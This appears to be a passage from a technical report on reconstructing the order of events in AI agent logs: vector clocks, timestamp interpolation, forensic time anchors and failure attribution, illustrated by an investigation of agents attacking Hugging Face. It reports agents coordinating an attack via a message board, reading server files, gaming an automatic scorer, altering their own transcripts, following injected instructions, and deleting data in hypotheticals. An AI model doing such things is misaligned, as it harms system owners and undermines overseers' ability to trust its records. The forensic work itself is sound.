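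The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of tied events. Ten tied events can have more than 3.6 million. But an investigator who only needs to know whether A came before B doesn't have to list them all. If all the events are tied, the investigator can follow the known links instead. A chain of links from A to B means A came first in every possible order. If no chain connects them in either direction, some possible orders have A first and others have B first.

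### Borrowing an order from other runs

Process mining, the study of how organisations work from the logs of their computer systems, constantly has to deal with tied timestamps. In three public logs that van der Aa and colleagues examined, 6%, 38% and 93% of cases contained at least one tie. In *eST² Miner*, Folz-Weinstein, Rennert and colleagues (2025) mention another log, from 2011, in which 87% of events have the same timestamp as the event before. They point out that any complete order of those events would be random.

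Van der Aa and colleagues propose partial order resolution, a method that gives each possible order a probability based on the rest of the log. They tested three ways to estimate these probabilities.

The strictest method estimates the probability of a possible order as the share of fully ordered cases whose entire sequence of activities matches it exactly. This works only if whole sequences repeat, which is rare in long agent runs.

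A more flexible estimator, the N-gram model, uses only the few activities just before each event, or only one when N = 2. To estimate how likely an agent is to open a storage area right after reading a credential, it takes the cases in which reading a credential has a clear place in the order and calculates the share in which opening storage comes next. It then multiplies the probabilities for each step in the sequence.

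The loosest estimator is called the weak order model. For each pair of activities in a sequence, it finds the share of cases containing both in which they occurred in the same order, regardless of what happened in between. It then multiplies the shares for all pairs.

To test the estimators, van der Aa and colleagues simulated logs from 500 artificial processes and removed the seconds from the timestamps, which created ties in about half of the cases. They then scored how closely each tied case followed its procedure, from 0 to 1, and compared the result with the score for the true order. The 2-gram model's average error was 0.032, which was 59% lower than the 0.078 from treating all orders as equally likely. The weak order model's error was 0.038 and the strictest model's was 0.042.

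These figures measure the error in a compliance score, not how often the method identified the right order. The method also did better on the three real logs, but there van der Aa and colleagues treated the order of entries in the file as the true order. For entries with the same timestamp, that order could come from whatever software sorted or exported the log, so the simulations are better evidence.

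For an investigator, the bigger problem is that the method favours whatever usually happens. Suppose an agent read a credential before opening a storage area in 98 of 100 earlier runs, and opened the storage area first in the other two. In a new run, the two events have the same timestamp. The weak order model assigns a 98% probability to the usual order and 2% to the reverse. But if the agent got into the storage area without a credential, through a flaw in the access controls, the reverse order is the main finding of the investigation. If the flaw was new and no earlier run had that order, the model assigns it a probability of zero. The method goes back to equal probabilities only if every possible order scores zero.

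Van der Aa and colleagues left the official procedure out of their estimates because using it would favour orders that comply. But if most recorded cases comply, learning from them has much the same effect. The method also assumes that ties occur independently of what happened in the case, but an agent that attacks a system with a fast script may produce many more ties than one doing ordinary work.

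The estimates are more useful for averages over many runs, where rare orders contribute little. In a single incident, they can show which order would be normal, but the investigator should still consider every order the evidence allows, however rare it has been.

### Order without clocks

Logs often contain evidence of order besides timestamps. *Beyond timestamps* (Dreier, Vanini et al., 2024) lists several kinds, including the position of a line in a log file and the row numbers that a database assigns as it adds entries. If software adds each line as the event happens, two lines stamped 17:06 are still in the right order. But the investigator has to know how the software writes its file, because some log files, such as those from Amazon's CloudTrail, have no meaningful order.

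Dreier and colleagues keep each type of evidence on its own timeline and connect the timelines through events that appear on more than one. The Firefox browser, for example, gives each website visit both a sequence number and a time, so a visit can link a timeline ordered by sequence number to one ordered by clock time. The result is a partial order of events. People who tamper with timestamps may overlook line positions and sequence numbers, so a conflict between these and the timestamps can expose the tampering.

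Line numbers can't order events on different machines, but messages can. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a relation called happened-before using three rules:

1. If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
2. Sending a message happened before receiving it.
3. If A happened before B, and B happened before C, then A happened before C.

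A process here can be an agent that does one thing at a time. If these rules don't connect two events in either direction, Lamport's relation leaves them unordered, and computer scientists call them concurrent. This means only that no recorded sequence of steps and messages leads from one to the other, so concurrent events may have happened an hour apart.

A vector clock records this relation as a system runs. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent, and adds one to its own counter at each event. When it sends a message, it attaches the list. The receiver compares that list with its own, keeps the larger number for each agent, and then adds one to its own counter for receiving the message.

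Suppose agents P, Q and R produce six events, all stamped 17:06:

| Event | What happened | Counters for P, Q, R |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | P reads a token from a server | 1, 0, 0 |
| P2 | P sends the token to Q | 2, 0, 0 |
| Q1 | Q lists the files in its workspace | 0, 1, 0 |
| Q2 | Q receives the token | 2, 2, 0 |
| Q3 | Q opens a storage area | 2, 3, 0 |
| R1 | R reads credentials from another server | 0, 0, 1 |

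One event happened before another if none of its counters is larger than the other's and at least one is smaller. P1 therefore happened before Q3, even though their timestamps tie. R1 and Q3 are concurrent, because R's counter is larger at R1 while P's and Q's are larger at Q3. The timestamps alone allow 720 orders of the six events, and the counters reduce them to 18.

The counters also show that no recorded message could have carried R's credentials to Q before Q opened the storage area. R may still have stolen them before then and left them in a shared folder. If nobody logged who read the folder, the counters don't include that path from R to Q. On the message board that agents used during the attack on Hugging Face, one post could have reached hundreds of readers. Without a record of who read it, an investigator can't tell which later actions it could have influenced.

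### What an agent could have known

Happened-before can also correct a conclusion that accurate timestamps seem to support. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a group of agents that review software changes. One, TestRunner, runs the tests, and another, Committer, decides whether to merge the change. TestRunner reports that the tests passed. It then finds a failure and sends an update, but Committer merges the change before the update arrives.

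Committer couldn't have known about the failure when it decided to merge. But a log sorted by the time each message was sent puts the failure before the merge, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that Committer ignored a failed test. The investigator needs to know which events had reached Committer when it decided, which a vector clock records and finer timestamps don't.

Causal Past Logic is a language for writing rules about this information. For instance, a rule can require that the latest TestRunner record visible to Committer shows that the tests have passed and have not failed since, and that the result is for the version Committer is about to merge. Each agent checks its own rules using a vector clock and the most recent information it has about the other agents. Bollig proved that this local check always gives the answer the logic defines for the events visible to the agent,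 and the main argument of the proof was checked by computer.

Keeping the counters added little overhead for a small group. With four agents, each event took less than a tenth of a millisecond to process, and each message carried about 1.2 kilobytes of extra data. In a separate test, going from two agents to 32 raised the extra data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes per message, so the overhead could become substantial for a group of several hundred. Investigators can also calculate the counters afterwards if the logs record every message with its sender and receiver.

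### Links inside agent logs

Few agent logs contain vector clocks, but many contain identifiers that provide some of the same evidence. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reconstructs security incidents from the logs of five agent frameworks. Its starting principle is that "Chronology alone is not causality", and the program accepts only three kinds of link between events.

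Three kinds of recorded link can rule out some orders of events that share a timestamp. A parent link records which earlier event started a later one. A call identifier appears on both a tool request and its result, so each result can be matched to its request even if an agent calls the same tool twice and the results arrive in the opposite order. For two requests and two results with the same timestamp, these identifiers reduce the possible orders from 24 to six, because each request must come before its result. The third kind of link records that a value from one event became a particular input to another, such as a file path that a tool took from a web page.

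In one example, an agent's planning step starts a file write and a separate shell command. The write finishes at time 4 and the command fails at time 6. The recorded links lead from the planning step to each action, but none connects the two, so AgentTriage leaves the write out of its explanation of the failure. Someone reading the log in time order might suspect that the write made the command fail.

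AgentTriage also requires more than matching text to establish where a value came from. In another test, a user asked an agent to write a certain marker to a protected file, and the agent did so. The marker appeared in both the request and the tool's input, but AgentTriage didn't attribute it to the request because the framework hadn't recorded where the input came from. That caution makes sense for a common word or file name. But an agent is very unlikely to produce a long random token by chance, so if the token matches one obtained in a theft, that is still strong evidence that the agent's token came from that theft, unless another theft yielded the same one.

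AgentTriage got the whole diagnosis and its supporting evidence right in 86% of 120 test cases labelled by human annotators. The best alternative, a language model that read the same records and filled in the same form, was right in 68%. Accuracy fell most when Ying and colleagues removed the step that follows links backwards from the final action. Of the links AgentTriage reported, 86% agreed with the annotators' labels, and it found 87% of the links the annotators had identified.

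The cases were controlled attacks with harmless contents, on systems that the researchers had set up to record the necessary events. An investigator who arrives after an incident may find that much less was recorded. Two of the five frameworks don't provide their own call identifiers, so the recording software had to create them. For one of these, Agent Zero, that software treats the previous event as the parent if no other is given, which brings back the assumption that the preceding event was the cause. AgentTriage also uses timestamps to choose the latest completed action as the one to explain, so a tie for the latest timestamp could make it choose the wrong action. It can decline to give a diagnosis if required evidence is missing, which is safer than guessing.

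Links also change how far apart two events appear to be. Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, compared two ways to draw an agent's run as a network of events. A sequence graph connects each event only to the next one. An influence graph keeps those connections and adds four more kinds:

- between saving a piece of information and reading it later
- between a result that contains an identifier and a later call that uses it
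- between tool calls that the agent made in the same message and that message
- between a tool call and its result

Researchers measured the distance from a malicious instruction, hidden in material the agent read, to a later sensitive action such as sending an email. In one run, the agent sent the email 16 steps after the instruction, but the influence graph connected the two by a path of only five steps. An agent can save a note early in a run and read it just before acting, so a much earlier event may be only a few links from the action in the graph.

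The distances in the two graphs differed for 440 of 454 such pairs, taken from 360 runs. The median was 23 steps in the sequence graph and 12 in the influence graph. Part of the difference came from linking tool calls to their results, which are arguably two halves of the same event. Without those links, the distances still differed for 413 pairs. Half of the malicious instructions in these tests worked by having the agent save something and retrieve it later, which makes shorter paths in the influence graph more likely. In a set of banking tasks without that pattern, where the median distance was only five steps, 34% of pairs had a shorter path.

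An investigator who searches only the last few steps before a failure could therefore miss an important source. But a short path in the influence graph doesn't prove a dependency. The graph keeps all the connections between consecutive events, so part of the path may show only that one event followed another. Hossain and Haldar say that they measure possible routes for influence, not causes.

### How one link narrows event intervals

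If a log shows that one event used something another event produced, the event that produced it came first. This order may also narrow the interval in which each event could have happened, because the earlier event can't have happened after the latest possible time for the later one, and the later event can't have happened before the earliest possible time for the earlier one.

In the example with event A at 0 to 60 seconds and event B at 30 to 90, B had only a 1/8 chance of having come first if the times were independent. If the investigator then discovers that A used a token that B produced, B must have come first. That means B happened by 60 seconds and A happened no earlier than 30, so both intervals shrink to 30 to 60 seconds. If B had instead used a token that A produced, A would certainly have come first, but neither interval would change.

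A narrower interval can then settle the order of events that aren't directly linked. Suppose a server log dates the theft of a credential to 17:06, with no seconds. A storage log shows that an agent used that credential at 17:06:20, and another log shows that somebody deleted files at 17:06:40. All the clocks are right. From the timestamps alone, the theft could have come after the deletion. But the theft had to come before the agent used the credential, so it happened before 17:06:21 and therefore before the deletion. An investigator can keep applying every link in this way until no interval changes.

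In 2005, Gladyshev and Patel described this use of earlier and later events and called it event time bounding, according to Dreier and colleagues. The method gives the earliest and latest times an event could have happened. Estimating a particular time between them requires further assumptions, such as how quickly the agent worked.

Sometimes narrowing leaves no possible time for an event. Willassen gives an example in which an event stamped 12 December 2002 depended on one stamped 9 February 2003. If the dependency is real, the clock can't have been right throughout, and somebody or something must have changed it. Willassen uses such contradictions to test theories about a clock's history. They can prove a theory wrong, but a theory that passes every test may still be false. In a log from several machines, a contradiction could also mean that the limit on clock error was too small, or that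 the supposed link between the events was a mistake.

### Possible influence and actual influence

The happened-before relation shows only that one event could have influenced another. In the example with agents P, Q and R, P read a token and sent it to Q before Q opened the storage area. Q may have used that token, but it may already have had another one, or the storage may have been open to everyone. Q also listed the files in its workspace (Q1) before it opened the storage area, and the listing may have had nothing to do with the access.

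Lamport's first rule produces many such links, because it places every step of a run before every later step. This is partly justified for a language model, which usually receives the earlier part of its transcript each time it acts and could respond to anything in it. But by the end of a long run, hundreds of events count as possible influences. The relation is better for ruling out causes than for choosing among the rest, and it can rule out a cause only if the logs include every route by which information could have travelled.

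Willassen uses a narrower definition, in which one event happened before another only if the later event depended on the earlier one's effects. Two steps of a program that don't use each other's results have no such link, even if one always runs first. Such a link is much stronger evidence of a cause, but the investigator has to establish the dependency first.

Logs can provide only part of that evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace agents' actions, separates records of what a step received and produced from claims about what it depended on. The software that runs an agent can log that a tool call received a document. But somebody has to rerun the step without the document, or use some other test of dependence, to find out whether the call would have been different. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent's own explanation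 can't replace such a test, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

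## Estimating missing times in agent transcripts

If an agent transcript lacks times for individual actions, investigators have to estimate them before comparing the transcript with other records. METR and Redwood Research had to do this for about 1,300 transcripts in August 2026, when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time. Some agents ran for days, so these barely narrowed down when each action happened. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the times of individual actions with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues developed their own method during their second visit to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 August, and substantially revised it on a third visit ten days later.

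### Finding moments when an agent saw the time

Agents sometimes find out the time while they work. An agent might run "date", a command that prints the computer's current date and time, or contact a web server, which usually includes them in its response. If the transcript includes the result, investigators know roughly when that action happened. An event they can date from independent evidence like this is a time anchor.

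A transcript also contains many dates that aren't anchors, such as a software package's release date or a timestamp in last week's log. So an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program that accepted a time only if it came from the right kind of tool call and result. The program also discarded times that fell outside the run or contradicted the order of the transcript, such as 14:20 between anchors at 15:00 and 15:05.

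Times from web servers had to be clearly fresh, because a cached response can contain the time of an earlier request. These checks catch large errors more easily than small ones, since the time in a cached response that was three minutes old could still fall between the times before and after it in the transcript.

The investigators sometimes used the time of an agent's first post on the message board as an extra anchor near the start of a transcript, but only if they could match the post to the command that created it and the time agreed with nearby anchors. The researchers and other AI agents checked samples of the program's output. They found some mistakes in the software and expect that others remain.

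### Filling in the times between anchors

For an action between two anchors, Wijk and his colleagues assumed that every message in between took equally long. A message here is a single action or a single stretch of reasoning. If the anchors are n messages apart, at times t₀ and t₁, the estimated time of the k-th message after the first anchor is

t₀ + (k/n)(t₁ − t₀).

Suppose an agent sees the time at 10:00:00 and again at 10:10:00, 20 messages later. Linear interpolation spaces the messages evenly, 30 seconds apart, which puts the fifth at 10:02:30. But if the first step was a program that ran for eight minutes, the other 19 steps took about six seconds each, and the fifth message actually came at about 10:08:25, almost six minutes after the estimate. The estimate for the first message is seven and a half minutes early, and the error shrinks with each later message until it reaches zero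 at 10:10:00.

The transcript shows the order of messages, so the fifth message came between the two anchors even if the agent's pace was uneven. Its event interval is the full ten minutes, and 10:02:30 is only a guess within it. If both anchors and the order of the transcript are right, an interpolated time can't be wrong by more than the gap between its anchors.

Actions before the first anchor or after the last have an anchor on only one side. If at least four nearby anchors showed that the agent was working at a steady pace, the investigators extrapolated by assuming that it had kept that pace. Otherwise they interpolated between the nearest anchor and the approximate start or end time of the run. Extrapolation is riskier because no second anchor limits the error. If an agent takes 30 seconds per message and then waits two hours for a program to finish, the estimated time of every later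 message will be about two hours too early.

Some agents' containers (the isolated environments they worked in) also reset to an earlier state, which erased recent activity from the transcript. The investigators adjusted for this, but OpenAI redacted the details, so outsiders can't check the adjustment.

### How accurate the estimates were

To test the method, Wijk and colleagues removed one anchor at a time, estimated its time from the anchors around it, and compared the estimate with the time the agent had seen. They did this for about 139,000 anchors, or more than 100 per transcript on average. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of errors were about a minute or less, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, but the fifth worst by only about 20 minutes.

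These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because anchors tend to cluster. Suppose an agent checks the time 100 times in the first hour of a ten-hour run and only once more, at the end. Almost all the tests will fall in the first hour, where neighbouring anchors are less than a minute apart. The remaining nine hours, where the estimates are likely to be poor, will barely affect the result.

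The investigators also tested only anchors that had a neighbor on each side and met a further condition on how close those neighbors were, so the test didn't measure errors from extrapolation. They write that it would have been better to hold out every anchor, but most of those tests would still have come from clusters. Removing whole blocks of anchors, to create gaps of an hour or more, would show how quickly errors grow as anchors become scarce. Within a cluster, though, the real estimates are probably slightly more accurate than the tested ones, because removing an anchor widens the gap around it.

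OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions for the investigators. Ten were anchors, and the times the agents had seen were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between anchors, and their estimated times were right to within a few minutes. This check can reveal errors that the larger test can't, such as a clock that was ten minutes slow throughout a run and shifted all of its anchors equally. But ten interpolated times are a small sample. Even if a quarter of all the interpolated times were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

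Wijk and his colleagues expect the errors to be fairly small in most of the places that matter, but to reach hours in some stretches that have few anchors or are near the start or end of a run.

### Which conclusions the errors allow

If two estimates could each be five minutes off, they have to be more than ten minutes apart for the order of the actions to be certain. For smaller gaps, the test results give rough odds. About 90% of estimates were within a minute, so if two agents' actions appear to be two minutes apart, the order should be right at least 80% of the time. That applies only where anchors are as dense as in the test. Estimates like these couldn't settle which of the two events at 17:06 on 12 July came first.

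Conclusions about changes over several hours are much safer. At about 04:40 on 11 July, an agent found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server. The share of message-board agents that had joined the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%, climbing rapidly around 06:00. An error of a few minutes in each agent's times wouldn't reverse that order.

Establishing which agent did something first is harder. At least three agents seem to have used one technique before the agent whose announcement made it popular on the board. The investigators suggest that the earlier agents may not have shared easy instructions for it, but add that the estimated times may be wrong. Another event seemed to predate the board. The investigators think the estimated time, the order of the transcript or their classification of the event was wrong.

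Such mistakes are more likely to matter when an investigator is looking for the earliest case. If the method dates hundreds of agents' actions and puts a few of them hours too early, those few will tend to appear first. Before naming an agent as the first, an investigator should check the anchors around its action.

Within a single transcript, durations depend on estimated times, but the order of actions doesn't. One agent's transcript ends about 22 seconds after a risky experiment, and the investigators concluded that the agent had probably crashed its own run. The exact number of seconds is doubtful because estimates are least reliable near the end of a transcript, so the better evidence is that the transcript stops so soon after the experiment.

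In another case, an agent warned others to stop an experiment because the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. In the surrounding 16 hours, no other five-minute period had more than four. Sixteen hours contain 192 such periods, so it would be quite a coincidence for the highest number to fall just before the warning. This supports the agent's theory that the experiment was ending the runs, although the investigators didn't have time to confirm it.

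### Tracing messages between agents

Messages can show the order of two agents' actions even if the estimated times are inaccurate. If one agent read a message that another had posted, the post came first, which is one of Lamport's rules for the happened-before relation. The investigators had a copy of the message board, but to use this rule they had to identify from the transcripts which agents wrote and read the messages.

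They first used tracing to check whether their transcripts were complete. They took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the specific action for 93 of them. It traced another six to an agent but not to an action, in some cases because the transcript ended too early or a reset had erased the activity. It found no writer for the last message. Given the sample size, the true share of messages traceable to an action could be between about 86% and 97%.

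A failed search doesn't prove that the writer's transcript is missing. In an earlier attempt, an AI agent searched only about 285 transcripts and found the writers of three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found the writers of six.

To connect the agents that wrote messages with those that read them, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every transcript in sections and pick out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read in each. A message counted as read only if the agent did more than see it. The investigators then matched the two sets, partly using identifiers in the messages.

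Suppose the estimated times put agent A's post at 14:07 and agent B's reading of it at 14:03. At least one estimate must be wrong, because B couldn't have read the post before it existed, however fast or slowly either agent worked. Everything A did before posting must therefore also have come before everything B did after reading the post.

A match can also improve the estimated times. The board's entries had timestamps, so if the server created A's entry at 14:06 and its clock was right, B read it no earlier than 14:06. The investigators used only an agent's first post as an anchor, but any post they can trace to an action could be one. Agents posted tens of thousands of messages, so the extra anchors might fill some of the gaps where no agent checked the time.

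Some findings depend on a chain of such messages. One agent came up with a way to make the automatic scorer send information back to the board after an agent had submitted its task. A coordinating agent later read reports of the first attempts and assigned others to continue the work. Those agents recruited another agent, which obtained the beginning of the command that ran the scorer on 11 July. The times alone couldn't connect this result to the idea from two days earlier, but the messages do.

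The matches also contain errors. They came from a dataset of about 110,000 apparently different messages, although the investigators had counted just over 70,000 messages and files on the board. Wijk and colleagues think some of the extra messages were duplicates, but that more were messages agents had tried and failed to post, for example because they were too long. Nobody could have read the failed posts, so any match with one is false unless the agent posted it successfully later. Agents had also altered some records in about 7% of the transcripts.

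### Time anchors in digital forensics

Forensic investigators have long used times from outside sources to check whether a computer's clock was right. *Was the clock correct?* (Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2024) defines a time anchor as a piece of data with both a time from the computer's own clock and one from a reliable outside source. The difference between the two times is the clock's error at that moment. METR's transcripts had no local clock times to correct, so each message's position took their place.

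In one experiment, Vanini and her colleagues set a Windows computer's clock back by about three hours and then searched Google. The browser recorded the search at 13:10:52, but the web address contained a time from an outside source, 16:05:55. The clock was therefore about 2 hours and 55 minutes slow. A visit to Outlook's website roughly ten minutes later gave almost the same offset.

An old timestamp from an outside source can be misleading. On a second computer, whose clock was right, the researchers reloaded a search page 51 minutes after the original search. The page's address still contained the time of the original search, so an investigator could easily have concluded that the computer's clock was 51 minutes fast. METR's method would have had the same problem if it had accepted stored web responses as anchors.

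Correct anchors on either side of a timestamp don't prove that the clock was right when the timestamp was recorded. Suppose anchors show that a computer's clock was right at 10:00 and 10:05, and a file's creation time is 10:02. Somebody could have set the clock back five hours that afternoon, created the file at 15:02 and then corrected the clock. The file's timestamp would fall between the anchors, even though the file was created hours after both.

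Vanini and colleagues therefore also look for signs that a clock jumped. In another experiment, they set a clock back almost four hours and then created a file. Windows logged the change from 17:01:26 to 13:07:31. The browser history also had consecutively numbered entries timed 16:55:34 and 13:21:29, which couldn't happen on a clock that only moved forward.

Transcripts are less vulnerable to this problem because the order of actions doesn't come from a clock. If the transcript is in the right order, an action recorded between two correct anchors happened between those two times, and only the agent's pace is uncertain.

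### Estimating the offset between two clocks

When two machines record the same exchange of messages, investigators can estimate the offset between their clocks without knowing whether either is right. Suppose machine A sends a request at a₁ by its own clock, and machine B receives it at b₁ by its clock. The request can't arrive before A sends it, so B's clock is ahead of A's by at most b₁ − a₁. If B then sends a reply at b₂ and A receives it at a₂, B's clock is ahead by at least b₂ − a₂. The offset θ therefore satisfies

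b₂ − a₂ ≤ θ ≤ b₁ − a₁.

The storage server from the earlier example has a clock that runs a minute fast. An agent's machine sends it a request at 17:06:30.0, which the server logs at 17:07:30.2. The server replies at 17:07:30.3, and the agent's machine receives the reply at 17:06:30.6. The server's clock is therefore between 59.7 and 60.2 seconds ahead. If both logs dropped fractions of a second, the range would be 59 to 61 seconds. Further exchanges can narrow the range as long as the offset doesn't change.

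Schatz, Mohay and Clark (2006), in *A correlation method for establishing provenance of timestamps in digital evidence*, estimated how a computer's clock behaved over time by comparing the computer's browser records with timestamped logs from proxy servers, which pass on web requests for an internet provider's customers. They found that real clocks don't always behave as investigators commonly assume. Ragnarsson (2013), in *Time skew analysis using web cookies*, wrote that the method performed well but is useless without proxy logs.

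Ragnarsson tried to use only data from the computer itself. A website can store a cookie, a small piece of data, in a visitor's browser, with an expiry time based on the website's clock. The browser records the cookie's creation time from the computer's clock. If the cookie was meant to last exactly a week but expires a week and nine minutes after its recorded creation, the computer's clock was probably nine minutes slow, though the cookie might have been meant to last a week and nine minutes.

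Ragnarsson collected 232 cookie lifetimes from popular websites and looked for the clock offset that fitted the most cookies. In a test on 2,899 real cookies with their creation times moved back by 83 seconds, the method ranked 83 seconds first. An offset of about two years ranked a fairly close second, but an investigator could rule it out by checking the computer's installation date.

Looking for several different offsets in one browser's history worked less well. At first it produced so many false results that the output was essentially unusable. The false results disappeared when Ragnarsson used only the six most common lifetimes. But Ragnarsson tested this change on the same cookies that had revealed the problem, so the method may do worse on other computers.

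Websites' clocks can also be wrong. *Timestamp analysis for quality validation of network forensic data* (2016) proposes comparing logged times with the dates in responses from several web servers and checking them statistically, which reduces reliance on any one server. METR's investigators could similarly check whether anchors from web servers, the "date" command and the message board agree.

### Testing a theory about a clock

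Even without outside times, investigators can test a theory about a clock against the timestamps it produced. Willassen treats a clock's reading as the reading of an ideal clock, which never runs backwards, plus a deviation that can change over time. A theory about the clock is a claim about what the deviation was and when it changed, for example, that the clock was right until noon on 3 May and an hour fast from then on.

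In Willassen's first test, the investigator subtracts the clock's supposed deviation from each timestamp. If a cause then has a later time than its effect, the theory about the clock is wrong. In the second test, the investigator looks for times that the clock could never have shown. If somebody moved the clock from 12:00 to 13:00 on 3 May and never moved it back, no event that day should have a timestamp of 12:30.

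METR's program also looked for anchors that contradicted the order of the transcript, and it always kept the order and discarded the anchor. This makes sense for stray dates in tool results. But a transcript whose messages were in the wrong order would produce the same contradictions, and discarding the anchors would hide the problem. Counting the anchors the program discarded from each transcript would be an easy way to find transcripts whose order needs checking.

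## Finding the step that made an agent fail

Once investigators know what the agents did and, as far as possible, in what order, they can look for the mistake that led to the failure. A long run can contain dozens of mistakes, but many are harmless because an agent corrects them or never uses the result. Researchers are developing programs to identify the responsible agent and step from the record of a failed run, a task they call automated failure attribution.

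### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. To test step t, an analyst keeps everything before it the same, replaces the mistaken action with a correct one, and lets the later steps adjust. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, step t is decisive when

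Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at t) = 0.

If several steps pass this test, the answer is the earliest.

Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 4, a second, fact-checking agent misses it at step 6, and the final answer is wrong. By this definition, the decisive error is at step 4, because the answer would have been right without the invented fact.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. In the same example, that is step 6, when the checker missed the invented fact, because the run could still have recovered until then. Under the first definition, blame tends to fall on the agent that introduced a problem, and under the second, on the agent that missed the last chance to fix it. A developer may want to know both, since the first suggests improving the researcher and the second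 suggests improving the checker.

Neither definition is easy to apply. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so the same agent may succeed from a given point on one attempt and fail on the next. The second definition is especially hard to apply literally, because there is nearly always some unlikely continuation in which an agent notices the mistake. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking which agent had the job of catching the mistake, so their answer depends partly on a judgement about roles.

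Even experts find these judgements hard. Three of them spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures for Zhang and colleagues, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failed run can have several plausible explanations. Its benchmark therefore ranks the suspected steps by how much the annotators agreed on them, instead of accepting only one answer.

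### When two agents act in the same minute

Both definitions assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so every step has a definite place in the order. That assumption fails when agents work in parallel and the log gives their actions the same timestamp.

Suppose two agents are freeing up space on a company's servers and must not lose any customer records. Agent A deletes the only backup of the records, and agent B deletes the live database. The log gives both deletions the time 17:06. Either one alone would have left a copy, but together they destroy the records. Preventing either deletion would have prevented the failure, so both count as decisive errors, and the answer under each definition depends on which came first:

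| Order of events | Earliest mistake whose correction prevents the failure | Step that makes failure inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| A deletes the backup, then B deletes the database | A's deletion | B's deletion |
| B deletes the database, then A deletes the backup | B's deletion | A's deletion |

The order of the deletions affects only which agent gets the blame here. The company loses its records either way, and stopping either agent would have saved them. An investigator who can't tell which deletion came first should report both.

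In other runs, the order determines which mistakes were decisive. Suppose agents A and B each save a different wrong exchange rate to the same file, which keeps only the latest value, and a third agent uses that value in an invoice. Only the mistake of the agent that saved last was decisive, because correcting the earlier rate would not have stopped the later one from overwriting it. The investigator may not need more precise timestamps to find the order, since the rate on the invoice shows which agent saved last.

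The timing of messages between agents can matter too. *Async-RBench* (2026) compares runs where a main agent receives its helpers' reports in a batch with runs where the reports arrive while it is working. In one database recovery task, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 each succeeded in a batched run but failed in the matching run where reports arrived separately. In both failures, the agent opened the database before any report had arrived, without backing up or decoding an encrypted log, and then filled in records from assumptions. With only two pairs of runs, chance could explain the difference. In other runs, agents made mistakes after a report interrupted them, but *Async-RBench* cautions that this order alone doesn't show that the interruption caused the mistake.

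### How often programs find the right step

Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best accuracy at the time was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Scores have since risen a lot. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) describes a program that traces the work backwards from a run's final result, using handoffs between agents and details that recur in different steps, such as a particular number. It then gives a language model detailed records of the steps it traced and a brief overview of the whole run. To save space, it replaces repeated passages with references and shortens very long reasoning and tool results. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the program named the right agent in 69.6% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 46.2%.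 With a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, it named the right step in 46.7%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the right step in 28.3% when it was simply given the whole log and asked for the answer.

In these tests the model also received the correct answer to the task that the agents had failed, and an investigator of a real incident may have nothing comparable. When Chen and colleagues withheld the correct answer in tests on a different set of failures, the share of steps found fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

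The decisive step is harder to find in long runs. On the part of Who&When where runs average about 52 steps, CoLFA found between 28% and 33% of the decisive steps, depending on the model. On LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, its best result was 23.6%. It came within five steps of the decisive one 36% of the time, which would at least give a human investigator a place to start reading.

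Methods score much higher on failures that researchers created on purpose. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserts an error. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the location of the error is known. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program on such runs and found the exact step in 90.9% of the 6,257 used. On the natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected, the same method found the step in 27.1%.

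Part of the gap comes from length. The runs with inserted errors average about six records each, and a random guess is right about 31% of the time. The natural failures average 27 steps, and a random guess is right about 9% of the time. Inserted errors may also be easy to recognise from cues unrelated to what the agents were doing, since the program still found 86.8% of them after Duan and colleagues had removed the task descriptions and hidden the content words. When they tested it on types of agent system that weren't in its training data, it found 49.0% of the steps overall, slightly less than the 49.4% it would have found by always choosing the last step.

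None of these benchmarks tests what happens when clock times are coarse. The closest case is a group of 597 runs in *Who&When Pro* in which several agents share a step number. Duan and colleagues adjusted their program to tell apart the agents within a shared step, which corrected 12 wrong diagnoses and made one correct diagnosis wrong. But even these records have a fixed order in the file, and if two look equally suspicious, the program chooses the one listed first. The published scores therefore measure how well programs do when the order of events is given. Researchers could measure the effect of ties by shuffling the records that share a step number and counting how often the program's answer changes.

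### What the agents saw

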